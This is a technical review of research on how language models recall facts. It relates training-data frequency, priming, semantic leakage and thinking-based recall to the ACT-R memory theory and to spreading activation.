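Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of these documents went from 10 to 10,000.

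Counting the documents that contain both names only roughly measures how often a fact appears. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, this count predicted accuracy better than counting either name alone. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the count for the subject nor the count for the answer predicted accuracy. How often a fact appears therefore seems to matter more than how often its subject or answer appears.

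Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. They had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their success shows that the questions were not confusing, but it doesn't measure how well people remember rare facts.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how popular the subjects of 14,000 questions were. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to about 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and GPT-3 got 19%.

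For some kinds of question, popularity had no apparent effect on accuracy. Models did well at naming the country of both famous and obscure subjects, probably because a name often suggests the country. When asked for the colour of something, they often answered "red". Guesses like these can be right without any memory of the fact, which weakens the correlation between frequency and accuracy.

### The shape of the curve

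To follow recall during training, researchers need a model such as OLMo, whose developers have published its training text and its intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages and counted the documents in which subject and answer appear together. The logarithm of this count correlated weakly with the probability of recall at 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, but the correlation had reached 0.95 by 30,000 steps and was 0.93 after 400,000.

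Over the range tested, recall is close to linear in log frequency. It levels off, as expected, when recall is almost perfect, which happened for OLMo on Russian facts with more than 1,000 documents. The correlation is much higher than the 0.4 for GPT-3 partly because it describes groups of facts. A model either answers a single question correctly or doesn't, so estimating a probability of recall requires averaging over many facts of similar frequency, which hides their differences.

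Frequency is a weaker guide to individual facts. For English, the best rule Liu and colleagues found predicted success for any fact with at least 108 documents, and it was right 82% of the time. OLMo answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate.

The timing of learning also fits ACT-R poorly. English accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and barely improved over the next 350,000. Under ACT-R, training eight times as long at an even pace should raise every base level by about 1.0, even after allowing for decay, so more of the remaining facts should have become recallable.

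An ACT-R chunk does not belong to a language, so reading a fact in English should count as a use of the chunk and make the fact easier to recall in Catalan. OLMo did recall some facts in Catalan that were rare in Catalan text but common in English, though this transfer was limited and mostly confined to certain relations involving names. The model seems to store a fact partly as one memory shared across languages and partly as a separate memory for each language.

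Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve directly. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 models of known size, the following equation accounted for 60% of the variation in quality:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the same function that ACT-R uses to turn activation into a probability of retrieval. Both equations therefore put the logarithm of frequency inside an S-shaped curve. Model size had a much larger effect than frequency. By these coefficients, making the model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,600. ACT-R's equations have no term for the size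 of a memory.

This result is hard to interpret because S reflects both how often a topic comes up and how many right answers it offers. A model asked to name any ten papers can choose from about 1.2 million works on climate change, but only 32 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their citation data are more informative because citations vary between individual papers. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right were mostly heavily cited papers, with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

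The S-shape also doesn't point to ACT-R in particular. Smith and colleagues arrived at it by treating recall as a signal that has to stand out from the crosstalk of other facts. In their account, frequency strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less noise. They chose the curve because it is convenient and bounded, and they say other forms could fit.

Frequency also affects how a model represents a relation internally, and here the relationship looks more like a threshold. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 relations, such as a country's capital. For each one they fitted a single linear map:

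o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer and o is the final vector. If the map is good, the same W and b take "France" to "Paris" and "Japan" to "Tokyo". To test a map, the researchers used it to edit the subject's vector and counted how often the model's answer changed as intended.

The success rate correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or answers (0.59) alone. It was consistently above 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether a relation reached this number of appearances early or late in training.

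These thresholds apply to whole relations, and a model can recall facts from relations that fall below them. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the linear map for them succeeded in 44% of cases. Yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples.

### Experiments that change frequency

Correlations cannot show that repetition itself makes a fact easier to recall, because common facts also appear in more varied wording and alongside more related facts. Their subjects are also better known, which can matter separately. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training several models on updated information and found that the strongest predictor of whether a model learned or kept new facts about an entity was how often that entity had appeared in the original training.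 Base-level activation counts uses of the fact itself, so it doesn't explain why a new fact should be easier to learn when its subject is familiar.

The frequency of names alone can also be a poor measure. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and asked OLMo-3-7B-Think questions about the documents. If common names give a model access to more knowledge, replacing them should harm its answers more than replacing rare names does. The correlation between name frequency and harm was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. This is only weak evidence against an effect of frequency, because the test averaged over all the names in a document and didn't measure how often the model had seen any particular fact.

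Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. The deleted documents made up about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. Training on those documents was therefore a cause of recall. Because they deleted all the relevant documents for each question, the experiment doesn't show how recall changes with each additional document.

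In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) set the number of repetitions directly. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer, and divided the people into nine groups. The biographies in the first group appeared once in training, those in the second twice, and so on up to 256 times. Because they assigned names and facts independently of the group, the groups differed systematically only in frequency.

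Small transformers trained on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 people rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. This is the best evidence that repetition causes recall, and the curve has broadly the shape ACT-R predicts.

The experiment was mainly meant to compare number formats for training, but the comparison also supports a logarithmic scale. Models trained with less precise 4-bit arithmetic needed 1.44 times as many exposures to reach 30% recall, 1.52 times as many for 50% and 1.48 times as many for 70%. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying exposures by a constant factor adds a constant amount of activation, here about 0.4 units. The factor varied more when the models trained on biographies alone.

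The table compares the slopes, meaning how much the odds of recall grow when frequency increases tenfold. The odds for Smith and colleagues come from treating their quality score as a probability.

| Source of the estimate | Growth in the odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| ACT-R with noise at 0.4 | 316 times |
| Lu and Zhang, web text with biographies | about 16 times |
| Smith and colleagues, scholarly references | 1.6 times |
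| Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM-176B | 1.5 times |

The last two curves are probably too flat because they average over very different facts. If each fact has its own steep curve but some can be recalled after 10 mentions and others only after 10,000, the average rises slowly. Inaccurate counts flatten it further. Lu and Zhang's facts are much more uniform and give a steeper curve, although ACT-R would still need about twice its usual noise to match it.

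Their experiment also tests which formula for associative strength is right. Each invented person has one employer, whether the biography appears once or 256 times. Given the name and the question, the true probability of that employer is always 1. If associative strength is ln[P(i|j) / P(i)], rare facts have stronger links, and these exactly cancel their lower base levels:

ln P(i) + ln[1 / P(i)] = 0

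Frequency should then make no difference. It does make a difference under the fan formula, because everyone in the experiment has the same number of facts, so the links to rare facts are no stronger than the links to common ones. Lu and Zhang's result therefore doesn't follow from the model having learned the true conditional probabilities. The model needs many repetitions to learn a fact that never varies, which looks more like strength building up with practice.

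### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

When a model fails to recall a rare fact, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by testing 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten questions about each.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the band Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded it, the researchers show the model the opening of the Wikipedia article up to where Paterson's name should appear. In one task the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about it. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to at least one of these tasks are correct.

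The test for whether a model knows a fact is harder. The model gets four questions without the article, two of which ask for the band instead of the bassist, and must answer each one correctly more than half the time. The researchers run this test both with thinking, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and without it. They always test encoding without thinking, so that the model can't work out a fact it hasn't stored.

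The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking. Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the less popular facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the less popular ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points.

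This fits a theory of retrieval strength. In ACT-R, a chunk with a low base level is still in memory, and good cues can bring it back. Suppose a question alone leaves a popular fact 0.7 units above the retrieval threshold and a rare fact 0.2 units above it. With noise at 0.4, the chances of recall are 85% and 62%. If the article's opening adds 1 unit of activation to both, the chances rise to 99% and 95%. The gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3, although the difference in base level hasn't changed.

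But the small gap in encoding is hard to interpret, because percentages near 100 have little room to differ. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the less popular facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an elevenfold difference, while its rates of recall failure differed by a factor of only 2.4. The definitions also favour encoding, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two tasks, but as known only after four out of four. Popularity may well affect both storage and retrieval. In smaller models such as Gemma3-4B, the gap in encoding was much larger.

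In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. In Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points in the less popular group and 11.3 points in the popular one.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored, and compare this to people who have a word on the tip of their tongue. The questions don't require a chain of reasoning. The models' right answers also became more consistent with thinking, so the authors rule out more varied answers and lucky hits as the main explanation for these models. In ACT-R terms, thinking could help because the text a model writes adds cues, but the experiment didn't test this.

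### Co-occurrence is not the same as knowing a fact

The studies so far mostly count how often two names appear together and check whether a model can produce one when given the other. A model could pass such a test after learning only that the words go together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that this often happens.

They invented countries, cities and facts about them, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. They then trained existing models on one of two kinds of text. The narrative text stated each fact directly, in ten wordings, while the referencing text left the reader to infer it. For example, a referencing passage gives several cities a colour each, then ends with the colour of Andoria's capital, so the reader has to match the colours to identify the city. The other cities are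 also mentioned alongside Andoria.

After training, the researchers compared the probability the models gave "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models trained on the narrative text gave it nearly the same probability in both cases, though they gave it a much higher probability than other cities. Models trained on the referencing text gave it a much lower probability after "not".

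The two groups also differed in how well they could use the facts. LLaMA 3 8B answered every simple question correctly after either kind of training, but on multiple-choice questions it scored 58% after the narrative text and 99% after the referencing text. On questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, it scored 39% and 93%, respectively. A model with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

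Zhang and colleagues also undid the training changes in a few layers at a time. Simple answers after narrative training depended on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. They then reset the upper two thirds of the layers after narrative training and trained the model on the same text again. Its multiple-choice score rose from 58% to 71%, which suggests that the easier pattern had been interfering with the fact.

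A serious objection to spreading activation as an account of knowledge is that, if associative strength comes from co-occurrence, "Andoria" and "capital" activate "Copperton" whether or not the sentence contains "not". The theory describes the models trained on narrative text rather well, but those models can do little with what they have learned.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues used only a few dozen invented facts, and their models had already finished their main training. Besides removing co-occurrence, the referencing text gives the model practice in using the fact as it learns to predict the colour. And if the other cities change from passage to passage, Copperton still appears with Andoria more often than any other city does.

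In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3-4B could learn to recite a new fact from a single repeated statement, but increasing the training from 24 steps to 192 did not make it better at applying the fact or combining it with others. Training on varied questions and restatements helped considerably. ACT-R's base level misses this difference because it counts every use equally, whatever the wording. Document counts from the web don't separate repetition from variety either. Even Lu and Zhang tested recall with sentences from the training biographies, so their curve mainly describes reciting.

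Labelled links would answer part of the objection. If the link from Andoria to Copperton is labelled "capital" and the link from Copperton to lions is labelled "famous for", a system can follow one and then the other. ACT-R already specifies the type of relation when it requests a chunk. The linear maps that Merullo and colleagues found could serve as similar labels in a transformer, because a single map represents "capital of" for any country. Good maps mostly form for relations whose facts are common in the training text, so we should expect these labels to be least reliable for rare facts.

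Labels can't represent "not", because it isn't a kind of link. To complete "The capital city of Andoria is not", a system has to retrieve Copperton and then choose something else. In ACT-R, separate rules handle that step after a chunk is retrieved. With labels and rules added, the theory could pass all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, but activation would then explain only how easily a fact is retrieved, and other parts of the system would have to explain what the model can do with it.

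## Do related words and facts prime a model's answers?

How often a fact has come up affects only the first term of the ACT-R equation, the base level. The second term depends on the cues present during recall, and it predicts that a related word or fact should make an answer easier to retrieve, an effect called priming. Psychologists have studied priming in people for more than fifty years, and several tests of language models reuse their word lists.

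### Priming in people

In a typical priming experiment, a person sees a word (the prime) and then a string of letters (the target), and has to decide as quickly as possible whether the target is a real word. David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed in 1971 that people do this faster when the two words are related. For example, they recognise "ski" sooner after "snow" than after an unrelated word. Spreading activation explains this because "snow" has already passed some activation to "ski" before the person reads "ski".

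People might also be guessing what comes next, and in 1977 James Neely found evidence that they do so when the delay between the words is long. *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework* (Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg, 2026) describes how psychologists have since distinguished long delays from short ones. A long delay gives people time to anticipate likely targets. When the delay is less than about 300 milliseconds, the leading theories attribute priming to an automatic effect of how memory stores related words.

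Even automatic priming doesn't prove that memory contains links. In a network theory, activation travels from the node for "snow" to the node for "ski". In rival theories, each word is a pattern of activity across many units, and "snow" primes "ski" because their patterns overlap. Both kinds of theory predict that more closely related words prime each other more. A transformer also represents concepts as overlapping patterns, so it could show priming because of that overlap, without having any links.

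Several of the tests below draw on the Semantic Priming Project, a public collection of responses from 768 students to thousands of word pairs. Priming in these data is reliable but small. The prime's relation to the target (close associate, weaker associate or unrelated) explains only about 3% of the variation in average response times.

### Single words as primes

Because a transformer has no counterpart to response time, researchers look for priming in its output probabilities. Training a model on a new fact can also prime related answers by changing its weights, but the tests in this section change only the prompt.

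Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, tested BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They took 2,112 targets from the Semantic Priming Project, each with a related and an unrelated prime, and placed the prime in front of a sentence with a blank. For the target "pilot", BERT had to complete "I want to become a ___" after either "airplane" or "table". The researchers measured priming as

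F = log₂ [P(target | related prime, sentence) / P(target | unrelated prime, sentence)]

A score of 1 means that the target is twice as probable after the related word. Like the frequency-weighted version of associative strength, the score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities.

BERT showed clear priming when the sentence gave little information about the missing word. The effect shrank as the sentence became more constraining, and priming in people also narrows in constraining sentences. Misra and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on single words when the context provides little other information.

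Part of the shrinkage is arithmetic, though. Suppose a related prime always adds 1 to the target's logit, compared with an unrelated one. A target with a probability of 1% then rises to 2.7%, for a score of 1.4, while a target already at 80% rises to 92%, for a score of only 0.2. The measured effect is seven times smaller even though the prime adds the same amount of activation in both cases.

The effect sometimes reverses, which arithmetic can't explain. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 78% after the unrelated prime "meteorite". After the related prime "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five words, so its probability was at most about 3%. In the most constraining sentences, related primes lowered the target's probability more often than they raised it.

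Competition from the prime itself accounts for some of these reversals. In a sentence about how a young artist spent many hours a day, "painting" had a probability of 79% when the prime was "champagne" but only 10% when it was "drawing", with 88% going to "drawing" itself. A prime activates itself more than anything else, so it will often be the top prediction when it also fits the blank. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found the same effect with a factual question in 2020. When they put "Cicero?" in front of "Platonism is named after", BERT predicted "Cicero" instead of "Plato". The bacon example is harder for the theory to explain. "Pork" doesn't fit the blank as well as "drawing" does, and BERT's predictions shifted towards "potatoes" and "tea", which have weaker links to pork than bacon has.

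Another early study, *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation ...* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023), compared GPT-3 with people more directly. It used GPT-3 embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a word or phrase, and treated the similarity between two words' vectors as the activation that one word passes to the other. For example, "lime" and "lemon" had a similarity of 0.35, while "tourist" and "lemon" had a similarity of −0.03. The type of prime explained 29% of the variation in these similarities, but only 3% of the variation in human response times.

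Similarity between the embeddings also depended much more on the kind of relation between words than people's priming did. Antonyms such as "introvert" and "extrovert" averaged around the 68th percentile of similarity, while words that often occur together in phrases, such as "mountain" and "top", averaged around the 30th. Digutsch and Kosinski conclude that GPT-3 organises words by meaning more than by co-occurrence, which would count against explaining associative strength by co-occurrence alone.

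The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. OpenAI designed the embedding model to capture similarity, and the study didn't test which words GPT-3 produces. Similarity is also the same in both directions, whereas one word can bring another to mind without the reverse being true. In BERT's actual predictions, however, synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category did prime each other, most strongly in sentences that gave no other clues.

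Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, compared GPT-2 with an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps only a running summary. For each model, they correlated a word's surprisal, which is high when the word is improbable, with its similarity to the average of the preceding words. The correlation was −0.48 for GPT-2 and −0.20 for the older network, so GPT-2 more strongly favoured words related to the preceding text. They present this as a rough analogue of spreading activation, and suggest it arises because a transformer can use every earlier word directly. GPT-2 had also trained on about ten times as much text, which could explain some of the difference.

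Surprisal from GPT-2 also predicted the N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger when a word is harder to process in its context. Some psychologists explain the N400 by spreading activation from the preceding words. But once Michaelov and colleagues had accounted for GPT-2's surprisal, adding the similarity between words did not improve their prediction of the N400. *Strong Prediction* (2024) similarly found that GPT-3's surprisal explained the N400 better than similarity did. Predicting the next word well may therefore be enough to produce the effects of relatedness in models, and perhaps in people, without a separate process of spreading activation.

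These models are old and weak by current standards, and none of these studies examined text that a model had written itself. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, September 2026) examined such text from seven newer models of up to 9 billion parameters, focusing mainly on sentence structure. After reading a sentence like "The woman gave the book to the man", the models more often completed a new sentence with the same structure, rather than the alternative "gave the man the book". This happened even when the two sentences shared no words or topic, and the effect was stronger when the new sentence continued with the same person.

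Completions that repeated the structure also repeated more of the first sentence's words and meaning. In Phi-2, similarity in meaning averaged 0.36 for these completions and 0.26 for the others, even when the sentences began with unrelated topics. Pucci and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that one kind of priming causes the other. Two sentences about giving something to someone will resemble each other anyway, so the structure may account for some of the similarity.

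### Semantic leakage

If activation spreads automatically, a word in the prompt should affect the answer even when the word is irrelevant to the question. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues found many examples of this effect, which they call semantic leakage (*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, 2024). Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". When the prompt described a man who liked koalas, the continuation gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves.

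The researchers score leakage by comparing two answers from the same model. The test prompt contains the irrelevant concept ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"), and the control prompt leaves it out ("His favorite food is"). An embedding model then measures how similar each answer is to "koalas". Each pair of prompts scores 1 if the test answer is more similar, 0 if the control answer is, and 0.5 if they tie. The leak rate is the average score over all pairs, and a model without leakage should score 50%.

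The leak rate would be 75% if the concept influenced only half of the answers, because half of the remaining answers would count as leaks by chance (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The score also doesn't measure how large each shift is, so an answer that leans slightly towards koalas counts as much as "eucalyptus leaves".

Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models on 109 prompts and found leak rates from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also judged the answers of Llama 3 70B Instruct. Their judgments gave a leak rate of 67%, compared with 71–77% for the automatic measures, so the automatic scores may be somewhat too high.

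Instruction-tuned models, which get extra training in following requests, leaked more than their base models. The table shows the leak rates based on BERTScore, one of the similarity measures.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

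Every difference except the 13B model's was statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones, and that a leaked association is an easy way to make an answer specific. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the stronger leakage reflects what developers reward more than how a model's memory works.

A low leak rate doesn't necessarily show better judgment either. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest generally leaked least, but it often gave the same answer whatever the prompt mentioned. For example, it continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the prompt described a house as charcoal black or emerald green. The 3B model had some of the highest leakage scores, largely because it repeated the colour from the prompt. Such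 repetition is a form of priming, but it gives little evidence about links between different concepts.

A model could also leak because it uses the concept to predict what the person is like. Someone who likes koalas may be slightly more likely to have unusual tastes in food. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, October 2026) tested this explanation by giving the concept to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models had leak rates well above 50%, and four of them leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

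Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with gender stereotypes. They compared "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and used neutral sentences as controls. When a stereotypically female concept was merely part of the scene, the share of answers identifying the person as female rose from 14% to 35%.

For four base models, they also measured the change in the log odds of "She" against "He" as the next word, which avoids the ceiling that affected the BERT scores. A stereotyped concept shifted the log odds towards the matching pronoun by 0.81 on average when the person engaged with it (multiplying the odds by about 2.2), and by 0.66 when it was only nearby (about 1.9).

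This result fits the activation equation unusually well, because the equation has no term for whom a cue describes. Any concept that receives attention passes on activation according to its associative strength. The additive account of recall suggests how this could happen inside a transformer. Pythia's subject heads raise attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for. If similar heads attend to "koalas", they could raise "eucalyptus" regardless of whose favourite food the prompt asks about. This is a guess, because none of the leakage studies traced the effect to particular heads.

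The models may instead be predicting text well. Writers rarely mention koalas for no reason, so after a sentence that mentions them, a second sentence about food is more likely to involve eucalyptus, even if it is about Michael. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as an influence stronger than we would expect in natural text, but their score compares a model only with itself. To show that the influence is too strong, they would have to compare the models' answers with what people write after the same prompts.

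The effect of idioms is harder to explain as good prediction. Given a story in which a woman gave a project "the green light", GPT-3.5 wrote that a man sent out invitations in a bright green envelope. Nothing in the story is green, so the colour most likely comes from the word's literal meaning, which the idiom doesn't use. This looks more like association between words than an inference about the story, though a writer might also make such a pun.

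### Facts that a model recalls for itself

Most people don't put a helpful prime before a question, but a model that thinks before it answers can write its own. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall stored facts, but did not establish why. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) test an explanation they call factual priming, which they base explicitly on Collins and Loftus. They propose that a model recalls related facts while it thinks, and that these facts make the answer easier to retrieve.

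They used models that can answer with or without thinking, so the weights were the same in both cases. They asked the 1,000 difficult factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 simple ones from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a given book. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the chance that at least one of k answers was right. Thinking raised this chance in all three models they tested, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. In one case, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer.

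Breaking a problem into steps doesn't seem to explain why thinking helps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the researchers found no evidence that thinking helped more with the others.

Their main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thinking gives a model more tokens to process before it answers, which might help regardless of what the tokens are. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

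The model might simply work better in its thinking mode, perhaps because it was trained more in that mode. The researchers therefore also tried using the sentence just once. This helped less than repeating it, so the additional computation must matter. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of meaningless text and then declined.

Next, Gekhman and colleagues tested the content of the thinking. They used another model to extract the facts from each piece of thinking and remove any that only repeated the question. They also removed any that identified the right answer or the answer Gemini had been about to give. Then they gave Gemini the remaining facts, either as additional context with thinking switched off or in place of its own thinking. As a control, they replaced the facts with meaningless text of about the same length.

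The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text in both conditions. On EntityQuestions, they worked as well as the full thinking when used in its place, although they were much shorter. However, the answer could still appear in the list as long as no statement tied it to the question, so the model might have picked a name from the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still clearly outperformed the meaningless text.

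Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off again and gave the model only the first nine kings from that list, and it still answered Birendra. When they replaced the nine names with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

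Gekhman and colleagues call this a classic case of factual priming, but a numbered list both activates related names and gives the model the number of kings before the missing one. Activation from "Nepal" and "king" would favour any well-known Nepalese king, so it can't explain by itself why the tenth should rank highest.

The table lists accuracy on a single attempt. The last three rows leave out 25 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions because the researchers lacked some kinds of thinking for them.

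| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only thinking that contains facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only thinking whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On a single attempt, meaningless text provided most of the benefit of thinking. ACT-R doesn't explain this part of the gain, because a repeated "Let me think." adds no cue related to the answer. The content of the thinking seems to matter more when the model has many attempts. Across the full range of attempts, meaningless text never matched real thinking, while the extracted facts recovered most of the advantage.

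### When the recalled facts are false

The facts a model generates to prime its own answer can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in each sample of the model's thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

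Much of this gap could come from differences between the questions. An obscure subject makes both false facts and a wrong answer more likely, even if neither causes the other. The researchers therefore compared samples of thinking about the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples containing false facts and ten containing correct facts. They plotted each question's success rate after false facts against its success rate after correct facts. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

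The slopes are weak evidence on their own, because random error in the success rates after correct facts would also flatten the line. The last two rows of the table offer another check, because they weight every question equally. Accuracy was only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points higher for thinking whose facts were all correct than for all thinking that contained facts. These differences understate the harm, because the larger group includes the correct samples. But they suggest that false facts do much less damage than the gaps of 15 and 39 points imply.

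The comparison also doesn't prove that the false facts cause the wrong answers. A misunderstanding of the question at the start of a sample could cause both. Testing whether the false facts are the cause would require inserting them into otherwise identical thinking and seeing whether the answers change.

### Spreading activation or ordinary use of context?

In factual priming, as in spreading activation, related facts make an answer more accessible. But in Collins and Loftus's theory, activation reaches neighbouring concepts without the person having to recall them one by one, whereas Gemini has to retrieve each fact, write it down and read it again. ACT-R can do something similar by retrieving one chunk and using it as a cue for the next, so its theory of cues fits factual priming better than the older idea that activation flows through a network. Factual priming is also closer to the deliberate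 anticipation that Neely found in people at long delays than to automatic priming.

Related facts may also help simply because they are good evidence for the answer. If a model has written down an author's other books and when they appeared, a reader could use these facts to narrow down the answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared related facts with meaningless text, but not with true facts about an unrelated subject, so their results can't separate the effect of related facts from any general benefit of having factual text in the prompt. Even a comparison with unrelated facts would not show whether related facts help by association or as evidence.

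Priming is weak evidence for links inside the model, because good prediction alone could produce it. Semantic leakage is better evidence for association, because the cue gives little or no reason for the answer. The two effects may well share a mechanism, since in both cases attention brings information from earlier text to the position where the model answers. If they do, association would help the model when the earlier text is relevant but mislead it otherwise.

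### Networks built from a model's associations

Another approach is to ask a model directly which words are related. In *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, Kinney (2025) gave two versions of Gemini 1.5 the 4,988 words from the Semantic Priming Project's word-recognition experiment and asked for a list of the other words related to each one. Kinney combined the lists into a network and counted the links on the shortest path between each prime and target.

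Kinney built 32 networks this way with different settings. In every network, a shorter path from prime to target went with faster recognition of the target by people. The networks from the smaller version of Gemini predicted response times better, although about a quarter of the relations it listed included a word that was not among the 4,988. These networks were dense, and their most distant words were four or five links apart, compared with eight to ten for the larger version.

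Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave three models a free association task. They presented about 12,000 words, 100 times each, and asked for the first three words that came to mind. They linked each word to its responses in a network, giving more weight to frequent responses. A separate program then placed activation on a prime and let it spread through the network step by step. People recognised a target faster when more activation reached it. Activation and recognition time had correlations between −0.61 and −0.66, compared with −0.63 for a network built from human associations.

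These correlations come from an easy test. The researchers used only 50 targets, and people recognised every one of them faster after the related prime, by at least two-thirds of a standard deviation. Most word pairs in the full dataset show far weaker effects. The test is also poor at distinguishing between networks. The networks predicted human responses about equally well, although each model's network differed greatly from the human one. Even when compared only on the words they shared, the two had just 13–23% of their combined links in common.

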